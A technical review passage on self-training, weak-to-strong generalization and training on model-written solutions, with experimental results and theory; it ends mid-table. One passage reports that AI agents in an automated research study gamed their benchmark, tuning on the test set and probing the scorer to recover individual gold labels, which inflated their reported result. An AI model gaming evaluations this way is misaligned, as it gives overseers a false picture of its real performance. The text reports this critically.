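Larger students did better with the same teacher mostly because larger networks do better anyway. A B1 student trained with a B0 teacher reached 79.5% accuracy, 2.2 points above the teacher's 77.3%. But the B1 network reaches 79.2% on gold labels alone, so the pseudo-labels added only 0.3 points. With a B1 teacher, the B1 student reached 79.9%.

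Using 8.1 million extra images gave most of the gain from using all 130 million, at least for a medium-sized network. EfficientNet-B4 scored 83.2% with gold labels only, 83.4% with about a million extra images, 83.9% with 8.1 million and 84.0% with all 130 million. The researchers note that a larger network might make more use of the remaining images.

### Why a student can correct its teacher

A student that reproduced every pseudo-label would also reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* how the student can avoid this if it must also give similar images the same answer.

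Suppose a teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 swan photographs as geese. Two photographs are neighbours if small distortions could make them look nearly the same. Suppose also that the swan photographs meet the expansion condition with a factor of 7, meaning that any small group of them, together with its swan neighbours, is at least seven times as large as the group alone.

A student that always gives neighbours the same answer might copy the teacher's mistake on 30 photographs. Those 30 have at least 210 neighbours, so it labels those neighbours geese too. At most 100 of the neighbours have the wrong pseudo-label, so the student contradicts at least 110 correct ones. Labelling the 30 photographs swans would contradict only 30 pseudo-labels. The student therefore fits its training labels better by correcting the mistake, even though nothing in its training data marks which labels are wrong.

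The formal version uses probabilities instead of counts. Let *Pᵢ* be the distribution of images in class *i*, and let *B*(*x*) be all the images within a small distance of some distorted version of *x*. Images *x* and *x′* are neighbours if *B*(*x*) and *B*(*x′*) overlap, and *N*(*V*) contains all neighbours of the images in a set *V*. The class satisfies (*a*, *c*)-expansion if

*Pᵢ*(*N*(*V*)) ≥ min{*c* × *Pᵢ*(*V*), 1} for every set *V* with *Pᵢ*(*V*) ≤ *a*.

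Let *ā* be the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. Wei and colleagues assume that *ā* is below one third and that every class satisfies expansion for sets up to size *ā*, with a factor above 3. They set *c* to this factor or 1/*ā*, whichever is smaller. They also assume that distortions rarely turn one class into another, and write *μ* for the share of images where this can happen. They then consider the student that minimises a weighted sum of two quantities: its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency between an image and its distorted versions. For this student they prove that

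student's error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × teacher's error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × *μ*.

With a teacher error of 10%, *c* = 7 and *μ* = 0, the student's error is at most 3.3%. Some errors can survive because the neighbours of a very small group might nearly all be mislabelled too. At *c* = 3 the bound only equals the teacher's error, so *c* has to be larger than 3 for the bound to guarantee an improvement.

The theory fits the noise experiments well. Random distortions push a student towards consistent answers, and stronger distortions give each image more neighbours, which raises *c*. But the proof concerns a student that is consistent under the worst distortion of each image, whereas Noisy Student samples distortions at random. Expansion is also hard to check on real photographs, because the condition concerns all possible images of a class and the images in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours.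 Wei and colleagues instead searched an image generator's outputs and found correctly classified neighbours of typical misclassified images.

The argument fails when the mistakes form a group of their own. Suppose the 100 mislabelled photographs are all the black swans, and no distortion makes a black swan look like a white one. The group has no neighbours outside itself, so its expansion factor is 1. A student can label every black swan a goose, match every pseudo-label and be perfectly consistent.

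The share of mislabelled examples also matters. If the teacher mislabelled 600 of the 1,000 swans, consistency could spread the wrong answer to the other 400. The earlier threshold example has both problems. The mislabelled items, 501 to 700, make up 40% of the positive items, and only those close to 700 have correctly labelled positive neighbours.

### Confirmation bias

Noisy Student finishes training each teacher before using its labels. Simpler methods let a model label images while it is still learning, so training on its early mistakes can reinforce them. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define confirmation bias as overfitting to a network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. In their experiments, the network became much more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on.

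They gave a network a few gold-labelled photographs from CIFAR-10 and updated its soft pseudo-labels for the others after every pass through the data. They then tried two safeguards. The first, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, which discourages extreme confidence. The second puts at least 16 gold-labelled images in every batch of 100. With 500 gold labels in total, a batch would otherwise contain about one. The table gives error rates in percent.

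| Safeguard | 500 gold labels | 4,000 gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 gold labels per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

With 500 labels and no safeguards, self-training may have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained on the 500 gold labels alone had a test error of 43.6%, though with stronger image distortion, so its error isn't strictly comparable with that of self-training. The safeguards were also less effective on a different network, which still had an error of 29.5% with both of them. Its error fell to 10.9% after Arazo and colleagues added more noise.

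*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise found that confirmation bias grows as gold labels become scarcer, and that better pseudo-labels help most early in training. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023) lists remedies that include giving uncertain pseudo-labels less weight, adjusting the confidence threshold during training, and restarting the model from fresh parameters after each round. Thresholds and weights work only when wrong labels are less confident than right ones, so they would not remove the black swans if the teacher labelled them geese with high confidence.

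Today's teachers are often large vision models already trained on huge image collections. In *Training a Student Expert via Semi-Supervised Foundation Model Distillation*, Taghavi, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined two such models, Grounding-DINO and SAM2, to outline every object in a photograph. They adapted this teacher with gold labels and its own pseudo-labels, then trained a student about one eleventh its size on both kinds of label. Finally, they trained the student on gold labels alone to remove bias from the pseudo-labels.

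On street scenes, the adapted teacher had an average precision (a score out of 100 for finding and outlining objects) of 30.5. The student scored 32.2 before the last stage and 33.9 after it, so half of its final lead over the teacher came from returning to the gold labels. On a more varied set of scenes, the corresponding scores were 15.2, 16.1 and 16.7. The student's image encoder was already pretrained, so the student didn't have to learn basic visual features from the teacher's labels. These gains also need some good gold labels for the last stage, much as Noisy Student needed ImageNet's labels.

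### Errors in ImageNet's gold labels

ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked people whether each one showed that class. A picture of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard therefore got only one label, which depended on the search that found it. Some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the 50,000 validation images that researchers use as a test set. They kept the original label where a group of models all agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each label the models proposed. An image could have several labels, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched any of them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

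| Predictions | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 88.38 | 90.55 |
| BiT-L | 87.55 | 90.54 |
| Original gold labels | 100 | 90.02 |
| ResNet-50, an older network | 76.10 | 82.94 |

Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L shrank from 0.83 points to 0.01 points, or about five images. The comparison may slightly favour BiT-L because its predictions, unlike Noisy Student's, were among the proposed labels. Even so, the original lead is poor evidence that machine-made labels for JFT were better than JFT's own.

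Both models also matched the new labels more often than the original gold labels did, so the original test counts some of their correct answers as mistakes.

The original test also rewards models for learning patterns in how people and searches produced the labels. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually show a monitor and a keyboard too. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, so it had learned which correct label ImageNet tends to use. Beyer and colleagues found that a one-point gain on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

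Northcutt and colleagues found errors in at least 6% of the validation labels, and estimated after an expert review that the true figure was closer to 20%. Correcting the errors they had found left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, the corrections almost reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

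They suggest that larger models learn systematic labelling errors more thoroughly. But part of the reversal may come from their method, which used ResNet-50's predictions to find suspicious labels and propose corrections. The corrected images are therefore ones that ResNet-50 tends to get right, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

In the most thorough revision so far, Volkov and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel the whole validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images needed several labels, and 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any ImageNet class. The new labels changed the ranking of some recent models. EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, dropped from third to fifth among ten models, behind two that had learned from images and text. Noisy Student's network stayed second, with 90.5%.

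On photographs with one correct class, Noisy Student's network was right 96.0% of the time where the original label was correct and 36.3% where the label was wrong. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 80.9% and 46.1%. Noisy Student's network was much better overall but worse where ImageNet's label was wrong, as we would expect if it had learned some of the dataset's systematic errors. The new labels aren't fully independent of models, though. When GPT-4o's answer differed from the annotators' on difficult images, they accepted or incorporated it about half the time. They also saw suggestions from such models during a final round of checks, which may have shifted the labels towards GPT-5.4's answers.

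## Weak-to-strong training: a strong model taught by a weaker one

Noisy Student's networks trained on both gold and machine-made labels, but in weak-to-strong training the student gets only labels made by a much weaker model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in 2023 as a stand-in for a problem they expect in the future, when people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. Their strong models usually beat the weak ones that taught them, but did not generally beat the same strong models trained on gold labels.

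### The experiment and its measure

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They first fine-tuned, or further trained, a small pretrained model on gold labels to produce the teacher. The teacher then labelled a second set of examples, and the researchers fine-tuned a large model on those labels to produce the student. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on gold labels as the gold baseline.

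They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (gold baseline − teacher)

PGR is 0% if the student only matches its teacher and 100% if it matches its gold baseline. In the earlier photograph experiment, it was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%. A smaller student with the same teacher scored 60.7%, but its gold baseline was 63.7%, so its PGR was 58%. A student with a higher PGR can therefore be less accurate, because PGR measures how much of the gap between the teacher and its own gold baseline the student closes.

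The main experiments covered three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions. The second was finding the best first move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. (Developers use such predictions as the score when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning.)

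| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

The student beat its teacher in nearly every combination of model sizes, which is surprising because it was trained only to imitate that teacher. Still, the table supports using gold labels when they are already available. On chess, some students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so labels from a very weak teacher can reduce performance.

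### What the student already had

The hope behind the experiment was that the weak teacher would only need to elicit skills the strong model already had, and several measurements fit this explanation. On many of the language tasks, giving the largest models five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so these models could already do much of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

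Burns and colleagues also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations without changing the network. On a selection of the language tasks, probes trained on gold labels reached an average accuracy of 72% on the original large model. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak teacher's labels, gold-label probes reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on gold labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the network, but the probes still needed gold labels to reach 78%.

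The strong model's skills may have been unusually easy to elicit here, because the pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the tests. An AI system that surpasses people would have skills that no human text demonstrates, and these may be harder to elicit. The photograph experiment is partial evidence against this concern, since its students had pretrained on unlabeled images and still recovered about half of the gap.

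Without pretraining, the student may have nothing for the weak teacher to elicit. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the student must find one informative direction among a great many. From a random start, the signal for that direction is too weak relative to the training noise, so the student fails even with gold labels and performs worse than the weak teacher.

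### Copying the teacher's mistakes

The students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, this copying often began to lower accuracy before the student had gone through the training data once. The student must have been learning what kinds of mistake the teacher makes, since it could not have been memorising individual examples by then.

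Early stopping limits this copying by ending training before the student fits its labels as closely as it can. On language tasks with a large gap between the models, stopping at the point of highest accuracy on gold labels gave a PGR about 15 points higher than stopping based on agreement with the teacher. That stopping rule requires gold labels, but the difference gives an idea of how much the copying lowered performance.

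Burns and colleagues also tried a confidence loss, which rewards the student for holding to its own answers. The training target for each example becomes

(1 − *α*) × teacher's probability + *α* × student's own hard answer

where the hard answer is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, the student currently answers "yes", and *α* is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, and training strengthens the student's answer although the teacher leans the other way. The weight *α* starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the student learns what the task is before it starts to overrule the teacher.

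The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher trained the largest student. A GPT-2-level teacher could bring GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. But the loss made smaller students slightly worse. It also used some outside information, because the researchers had balanced the datasets to have equal numbers of each answer and so set the threshold for a "yes" so that half of each batch fell above it. They also checked their methods against gold labels many times during development, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of these checks.

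Larger students unexpectedly copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future models. Nothing in particular would have made their students good at predicting a small language model's errors, but a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human errors.

### Reproducible errors and pure noise

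To test how much this matters, they ran the science-question comparison described earlier, in which the student overcame random errors in its labels but not a weaker model's errors. The teachers and the student were all linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for the questions. Each teacher used only the first *k* features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any teacher exactly by giving the remaining features a weight of zero. The teachers trained on 10,000 gold-labelled questions and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

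The researchers also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the 300-feature teacher's labels. The student roughly matched that teacher's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own mistakes.

Language models behaved similarly under full fine-tuning. When all the wrong labels fell on the longest questions, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned those of a weak model. In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's answer into every question, so that copying it took no skill. The average PGR dropped from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. The gains in the main experiments thus depended on the teachers being hard for the students to imitate.

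### Attempts to close the gap

Other remedies worked only on some tasks. Passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size helped the largest students in chess, but helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the human preferences, added 10 to 20 points of PGR. Training only on the teacher's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%.

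EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of them, but the average gain could be due to chance (*p* = 0.135). Retraining a fresh student on the first student's answers brought no consistent gain, and dropping the labels that looked most suspicious did worse than plain fine-tuning. The small gain from the confidence loss is consistent with the OpenAI result, where it also made little difference for models of this size.

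In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. On a dataset of chat preferences, two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

Such gains can come from the student itself, which supplies much of the training signal in one of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%. The method records which reply the student prefers before any training, and estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example. It combines this preference and the reliability estimate into a new label by Bayes' rule, trains the student on the new labels, and uses the trained student to revise them again.

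The 97% is probably too high. The agents could score their predictions against the gold labels as often as they liked, so they could tune on the test set. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best, and some worked out individual gold labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The best method carried over to new mathematics and coding datasets, while another carried over only to mathematics. When the researchers tried the Bayes method with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, on the company's own training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. *Trust Functions* (2026), which trains a network to identify reliable weak labels from internal activations, still describes the gap to gold-trained models as persistent.

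### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how much a student should gain from failing to copy its teacher. They call the remaining disagreement between the two the misfit. With all three quantities measured as mean squared differences, their result is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + remainder.

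If the teacher's error is 0.10, the misfit is 0.04 and the remainder is zero, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof is geometric. Each possible function is a point, and the functions that the student can represent form a region that contains the truth but usually not the teacher. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the teacher. In the triangle formed by student, teacher and truth, the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step from the student towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher, but the student is already at the closest point. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

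This argument works only if the small step stays inside the region. That is guaranteed when the region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Without convexity, the result can fail badly. Suppose the right output is 0, the teacher outputs 6, and the student can output only 0 or 10. The student picks 10 because it is closer to 6. The teacher's squared error is 36 and the misfit is 16, so by the inequality without a remainder, the student's squared error should be at most 20, but it is 100.

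Convexity holds when the model predicts a number and training adjusts only its last linear layer. The remainder is zero if the student can also represent the truth exactly and has unlimited pseudo-labelled data. Otherwise, Charikar and colleagues bound it by two kinds of terms. The first kind grows with the square root of the student's best achievable error. The second shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In their experiments on artificial and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit. The inequality also explains the result on the science questions, where a student that could represent its teacher exactly had almost no misfit and therefore almost no gain.

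*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to the losses that classifiers use, but still assumes that the set of possible models is convex. Ordinary classifiers violate this assumption, because averaging the softmax outputs of two of them generally gives a function that no single one could produce.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption and the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Its inequality holds on average over many training runs and gives an explicit remainder. For squared loss, the remainder is proportional to the student's typical distance from the truth multiplied by its typical distance from the average of all the teachers that could have led to this student. If the student comes close to this average, the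 remainder is small and the student keeps its gain. This suggests training on the combined labels of several teachers, which earlier experiments had found useful.

The remainder depends on the truth, so nobody can compute it without gold labels. The misfit alone is easy to measure but proves little, since a student that answered at random would also often disagree with its teacher.

### Limits on time, data and width

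A student with enough capacity and data can copy everything, including the teacher's errors, unless something else prevents it. Training time is one candidate. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is made of fixed random features, so that only the output weights learn. The teacher has a limited number of features and is as good as that number allows, while the student has infinitely many features.

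Part of the student's error comes from what it has not yet learned, and this part falls during training. The rest comes from the teacher's mistakes, and it rises. If the target is scaled to have size 1, the total error starts at 1 and ends at the teacher's error, but it can fall far below that during training. The lowest possible value is the square of the teacher's error, so a student whose teacher has an error of 0.1 can reach 0.01 at best. Students can get close to this limit when the target has a single level of complexity. With a mixture of levels, each may need a different stopping time. The results assume that the random features behave like Gaussian variables, an assumption that agrees with the simulations. With gold labels, the same student could keep training until its error vanished.

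*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar rise and fall in a student that learns its own features. Its artificial images contain easy signals, hard signals or both, just as a photograph of a dog may show its face, its tail or both. The teacher can learn only the easy signals and does no better than chance on images without them. But it correctly labels the images with both signals, and from these the student learns the hard signals too. Like the expansion condition for Noisy Student, this requires a link between the examples the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong. With plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero error while its predictions still differ from many of its training labels. If it trains until it fits them all, its error returns to about the teacher's level.

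Limiting the number of pseudo-labels can have the same effect as a time limit. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave teacher and student the same linear model and the same training rule, with no early stopping. Suppose the model has 1,000 coefficients. The student can work out every coefficient from 1,000 pseudo-labels, so it becomes an exact copy of its teacher. It can't do this from 300, so the training rule picks the smallest set of coefficients that fits, which discards part of what the teacher learned. The student beats its teacher if the discarded part is mostly noise and does worse if it is mostly signal. The useful range of label counts depends on the amount of noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary in different directions.

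Zeinalpour and Najafi then gave the student more random features than its teacher. Whichever was scarcer, pseudo-labels or features, did the filtering, and adding more of the other only helped. They cite a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. Agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to how much training or data to use, because it keeps improving as the student copies more of the teacher's mistakes.

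### When the data share a bias

Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. The link between background and animal is called a spurious correlation. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) asked what happens when spurious correlations occur both in the teacher's gold-labelled data and in the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student.

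How much the student gains over its teacher depends on the share of unusual examples, such as cows in a desert, in the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data. If the shares are equal, a student with enough pseudo-labels always beats its teacher in the mathematical model, however rare the unusual examples are. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can vanish no matter how many pseudo-labels the student gets. Shares of 5% and 15% give a squared difference of 0.01, while shares of 5% and 45% give 0.16. Balancing only the unlabelled data can therefore reduce the student's gain over a teacher that learned from unbalanced data.

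A shared bias can still do harm, because a student can outperform a biased teacher and remain biased itself. The model also assumes that both networks can represent the right rule and go wrong only because their data are limited and noisy, so it doesn't cover a teacher that is unable to tell a cow from a pasture. Even so, experiments with real image classifiers followed the predicted pattern.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about after the first round, with a loss that gives less weight to labels the student strongly disagrees with. Nobody has to mark which examples are unusual. Across ten teacher-student pairs, this consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training when the shares were far apart. The method depends on the student's confidence being reliable, so it could leave confident mistakes uncorrected.

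### Choosing a teacher

The obvious way to choose between several weak teachers is to take the most accurate one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this can be the wrong choice. For squared loss and a student that can represent only certain functions, such as a linear layer on fixed features, they show that

student's error = its error with gold labels + the part of the teacher's error that it can represent.

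The student filters out the part of the teacher's error that it can't learn. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. This can happen if, for instance, the student's error with gold labels is 2 and the teacher's error consists of one part of size 4 and another of size 1. A student that filters out the larger part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while a student that filters out the smaller part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its teacher's. A teacher with a large error can therefore be the better choice if the student can't learn most of that error.

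Unlabelled data cannot show whether learning from a weaker teacher will help. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' predictions and the resulting students are identical, and only the true values differ. Learning from the first teacher raises the squared error by 1 in one situation and lowers it by 3 in the other. The best way to weight the two teachers also reverses. Methods that judge teachers by how often they agree cannot distinguish the two situations.

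A few gold labels can be used to choose the weights. The number needed grows with the number of teachers being compared, not with the size of the student, because the labels only have to distinguish between a handful of candidate students. The proofs cover only students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, so they don't apply to full fine-tuning of a language model.

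## Training on solutions written by models instead of people

Weak-to-strong teachers mostly supply short labels, such as "yes" or a chess move. In mathematics and programming, the training target is usually a whole worked solution, and language models often learn more from model-written solutions than from correct human-written ones. Researchers usually still use an answer key to choose which solutions to keep, so the model's text replaces the human explanation but not the gold label. In some experiments, models learned more even from model-written solutions with wrong final answers than from correct human-written ones.

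### Expert iteration in board games

Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), using the board game Hex. Their neural network guided a search program, learned to predict the moves the search found, and then guided the next search. Starting without any human games, their program beat MoHex 1.0, an earlier champion program.

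*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind Go program that used the same idea on a much larger scale. Its network learned from games against itself to predict the winner and the share of the search that went to each move, which is a kind of soft label. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on moves from human experts' games. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-trained player beat it within 24 hours of training.

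A professional's move is a gold label for what a strong human would play, and the human-trained network was better at predicting those moves. But it is only an indirect signal of which move wins. Self-play provided gold labels for who won each game, because the rules of Go determine the winner. It also produced nearly five million games in three days, so the result does not separate the effect of label quality from that of quantity.

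### ReST-EM

For language models, sampling many solutions can take the place of the search. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested a simple version called ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models:

1. Sample 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from a collection called MATH, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from a collection called APPS.
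2. Keep the solutions whose final answer matches the answer key, or the programs that pass the tests. Use at most ten per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.
3. Fine-tune the original model on what remains.
4. Sample new solutions from the fine-tuned model and repeat.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a general method that alternates between two such steps. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model writes solution *y* to problem *x*, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the check accepts the solution and 0 if not. The accepted solutions are then samples from

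*q*(*y*|*x*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) × *p*(*y*|*x*) / *P*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the model's chance of solving the problem. Suppose the model writes one correct solution with probability 0.15, another with probability 0.10, and something wrong the rest of the time. Then *q* gives the two correct solutions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and fine-tuning moves the model towards *q*.

Of all the distributions that contain only accepted solutions, *q* is the closest to the model's current one. The distance between them, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is −log *P*(*x*), or about 1.4 in this example. A person's solution may be one that the model would almost never write, and training on it then requires a much larger change. (The cap of ten solutions and the sampling settings make the real training set differ somewhat from *q*.)

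ReST-EM raised test accuracy on MATH by 5.9 points for a smaller model and 6.3 points for the largest one. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions did clearly worse, especially for the largest model.

This comparison favours ReST-EM, because it uses up to ten solutions per problem and the human-written data has only one. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on the roughly 5,000 MATH problems for which they had at least one correct model-written solution. They trained one copy of the model on one human solution per problem, and another on one randomly chosen correct model solution. The copy trained on model-written solutions still did better. Training a smaller model on the largest model's solutions also worked better than training it on human solutions.

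Accuracy on the training problems rose with every round, but test accuracy did not keep up. On MATH, the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, which has about a third as many problems, a second round lowered test accuracy. The researchers suspect overfitting to the small set of problems. The theory guarantees only that a lower bound on the model's chance of solving the training problems never falls, and this guarantee does not extend to new problems.

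A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3% on MATH, so repeated rounds may help for reasons beyond the extra data. But differences this small could be due to chance. In another test, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000.

### The answer key's contribution

Both sides of the ReST-EM comparison used gold answers to the training problems, and the programming tests are gold information too. Only the source of the explanations differed, so the comparison does not show that a model can do without gold labels.

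The key can supply a lot of information. If a model solves a problem once in 32 attempts, identifying the correct attempt takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits, all of which come from the key. If the model never solves the problem, there is no correct attempt to select, and the problem drops out of training. This happened to roughly a third of the MATH problems in the stricter test. A human solution can still help with such problems if the model can learn from it.

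Filtering therefore works best on problems that a model already solves some of the time. Singh and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model also outperformed the original when both could make many attempts, but its advantage was usually greatest with a single attempt. Fine-tuning seems to have drawn out existing ability more than it taught the model new mathematics.

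### Solutions with wrong final answers

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested training on solutions that a filter for right answers would discard. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. One training set contained model solutions with right answers, another contained model solutions with wrong answers, and a third contained correct human solutions. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of smaller models fine-tuned on each set. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and MBPP consists of short Python programming tasks.

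| Student and test | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answers | Model solutions, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40 | 43 | 49 |

The two-point leads on MATH are weak evidence, because each amounts to ten of 500 test problems and the researchers report the best test score that each run reached. The 11-point and 20-point leads on GSM8K are much too large to dismiss for those reasons, and the human solutions and wrong model solutions covered the same 594 problems. Some of the "wrong" solutions may have been right, since answer checkers reject some correct answers, but this probably doesn't explain such large leads.

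The human solutions were a weak baseline, however. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH after fine-tuning on thousands of them, the same as it scored without fine-tuning when its prompt contained four solved examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already scored 53% on MATH, gained little from fine-tuning on any of the human or model-written solutions.

Correctness mattered more in Countdown, a game where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on right solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones, and two other models showed similar gaps. A solution to a word problem may still demonstrate a sound method if it has one arithmetic slip, but in Countdown the sequence of operations is the whole solution. The Countdown dataset has no human solutions to compare with these.

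Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from a weaker teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. Fine-tuning on only the teacher's incorrect solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five tests from 30.71% to 43.77%. Fine-tuning on all the teacher's solutions raised it to 45.57%, and fine-tuning on only the correct ones raised it to 50.76%.

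The 13-point gain is over the untrained student, not over a student trained on human solutions. The teacher averaged only 30.86%, so the student probably learned mainly to write out its reasoning at length, which helped it make better use of mathematics it already knew. In one example, the student's answer grew from 307 to 984 tokens (words or parts of words), and the student corrected the teacher's arithmetic. The comparison between right and wrong solutions is also loosely controlled, because the teacher wrote one solution per problem, so the two sets cover different problems.

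### Traces from the wrong maze

The text a model writes before its final answer is often called a reasoning trace. In ordinary mathematics, a trace with a wrong answer can still contain many useful steps. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) removed this possibility by pairing problems with unrelated traces.

The networks started from random parameters and were trained to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard algorithm that explores cells in order of the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. A trace lists every cell A* considers. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. In the swapped version, the trace came from a different maze, but the path was still correct for the maze in the example.

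The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved by networks that each trained on 500,000 mazes. The mazes in the first three rows have no loops, and those in the last two are cave-like and have loops.

| Training examples | New mazes without loops | New cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 |
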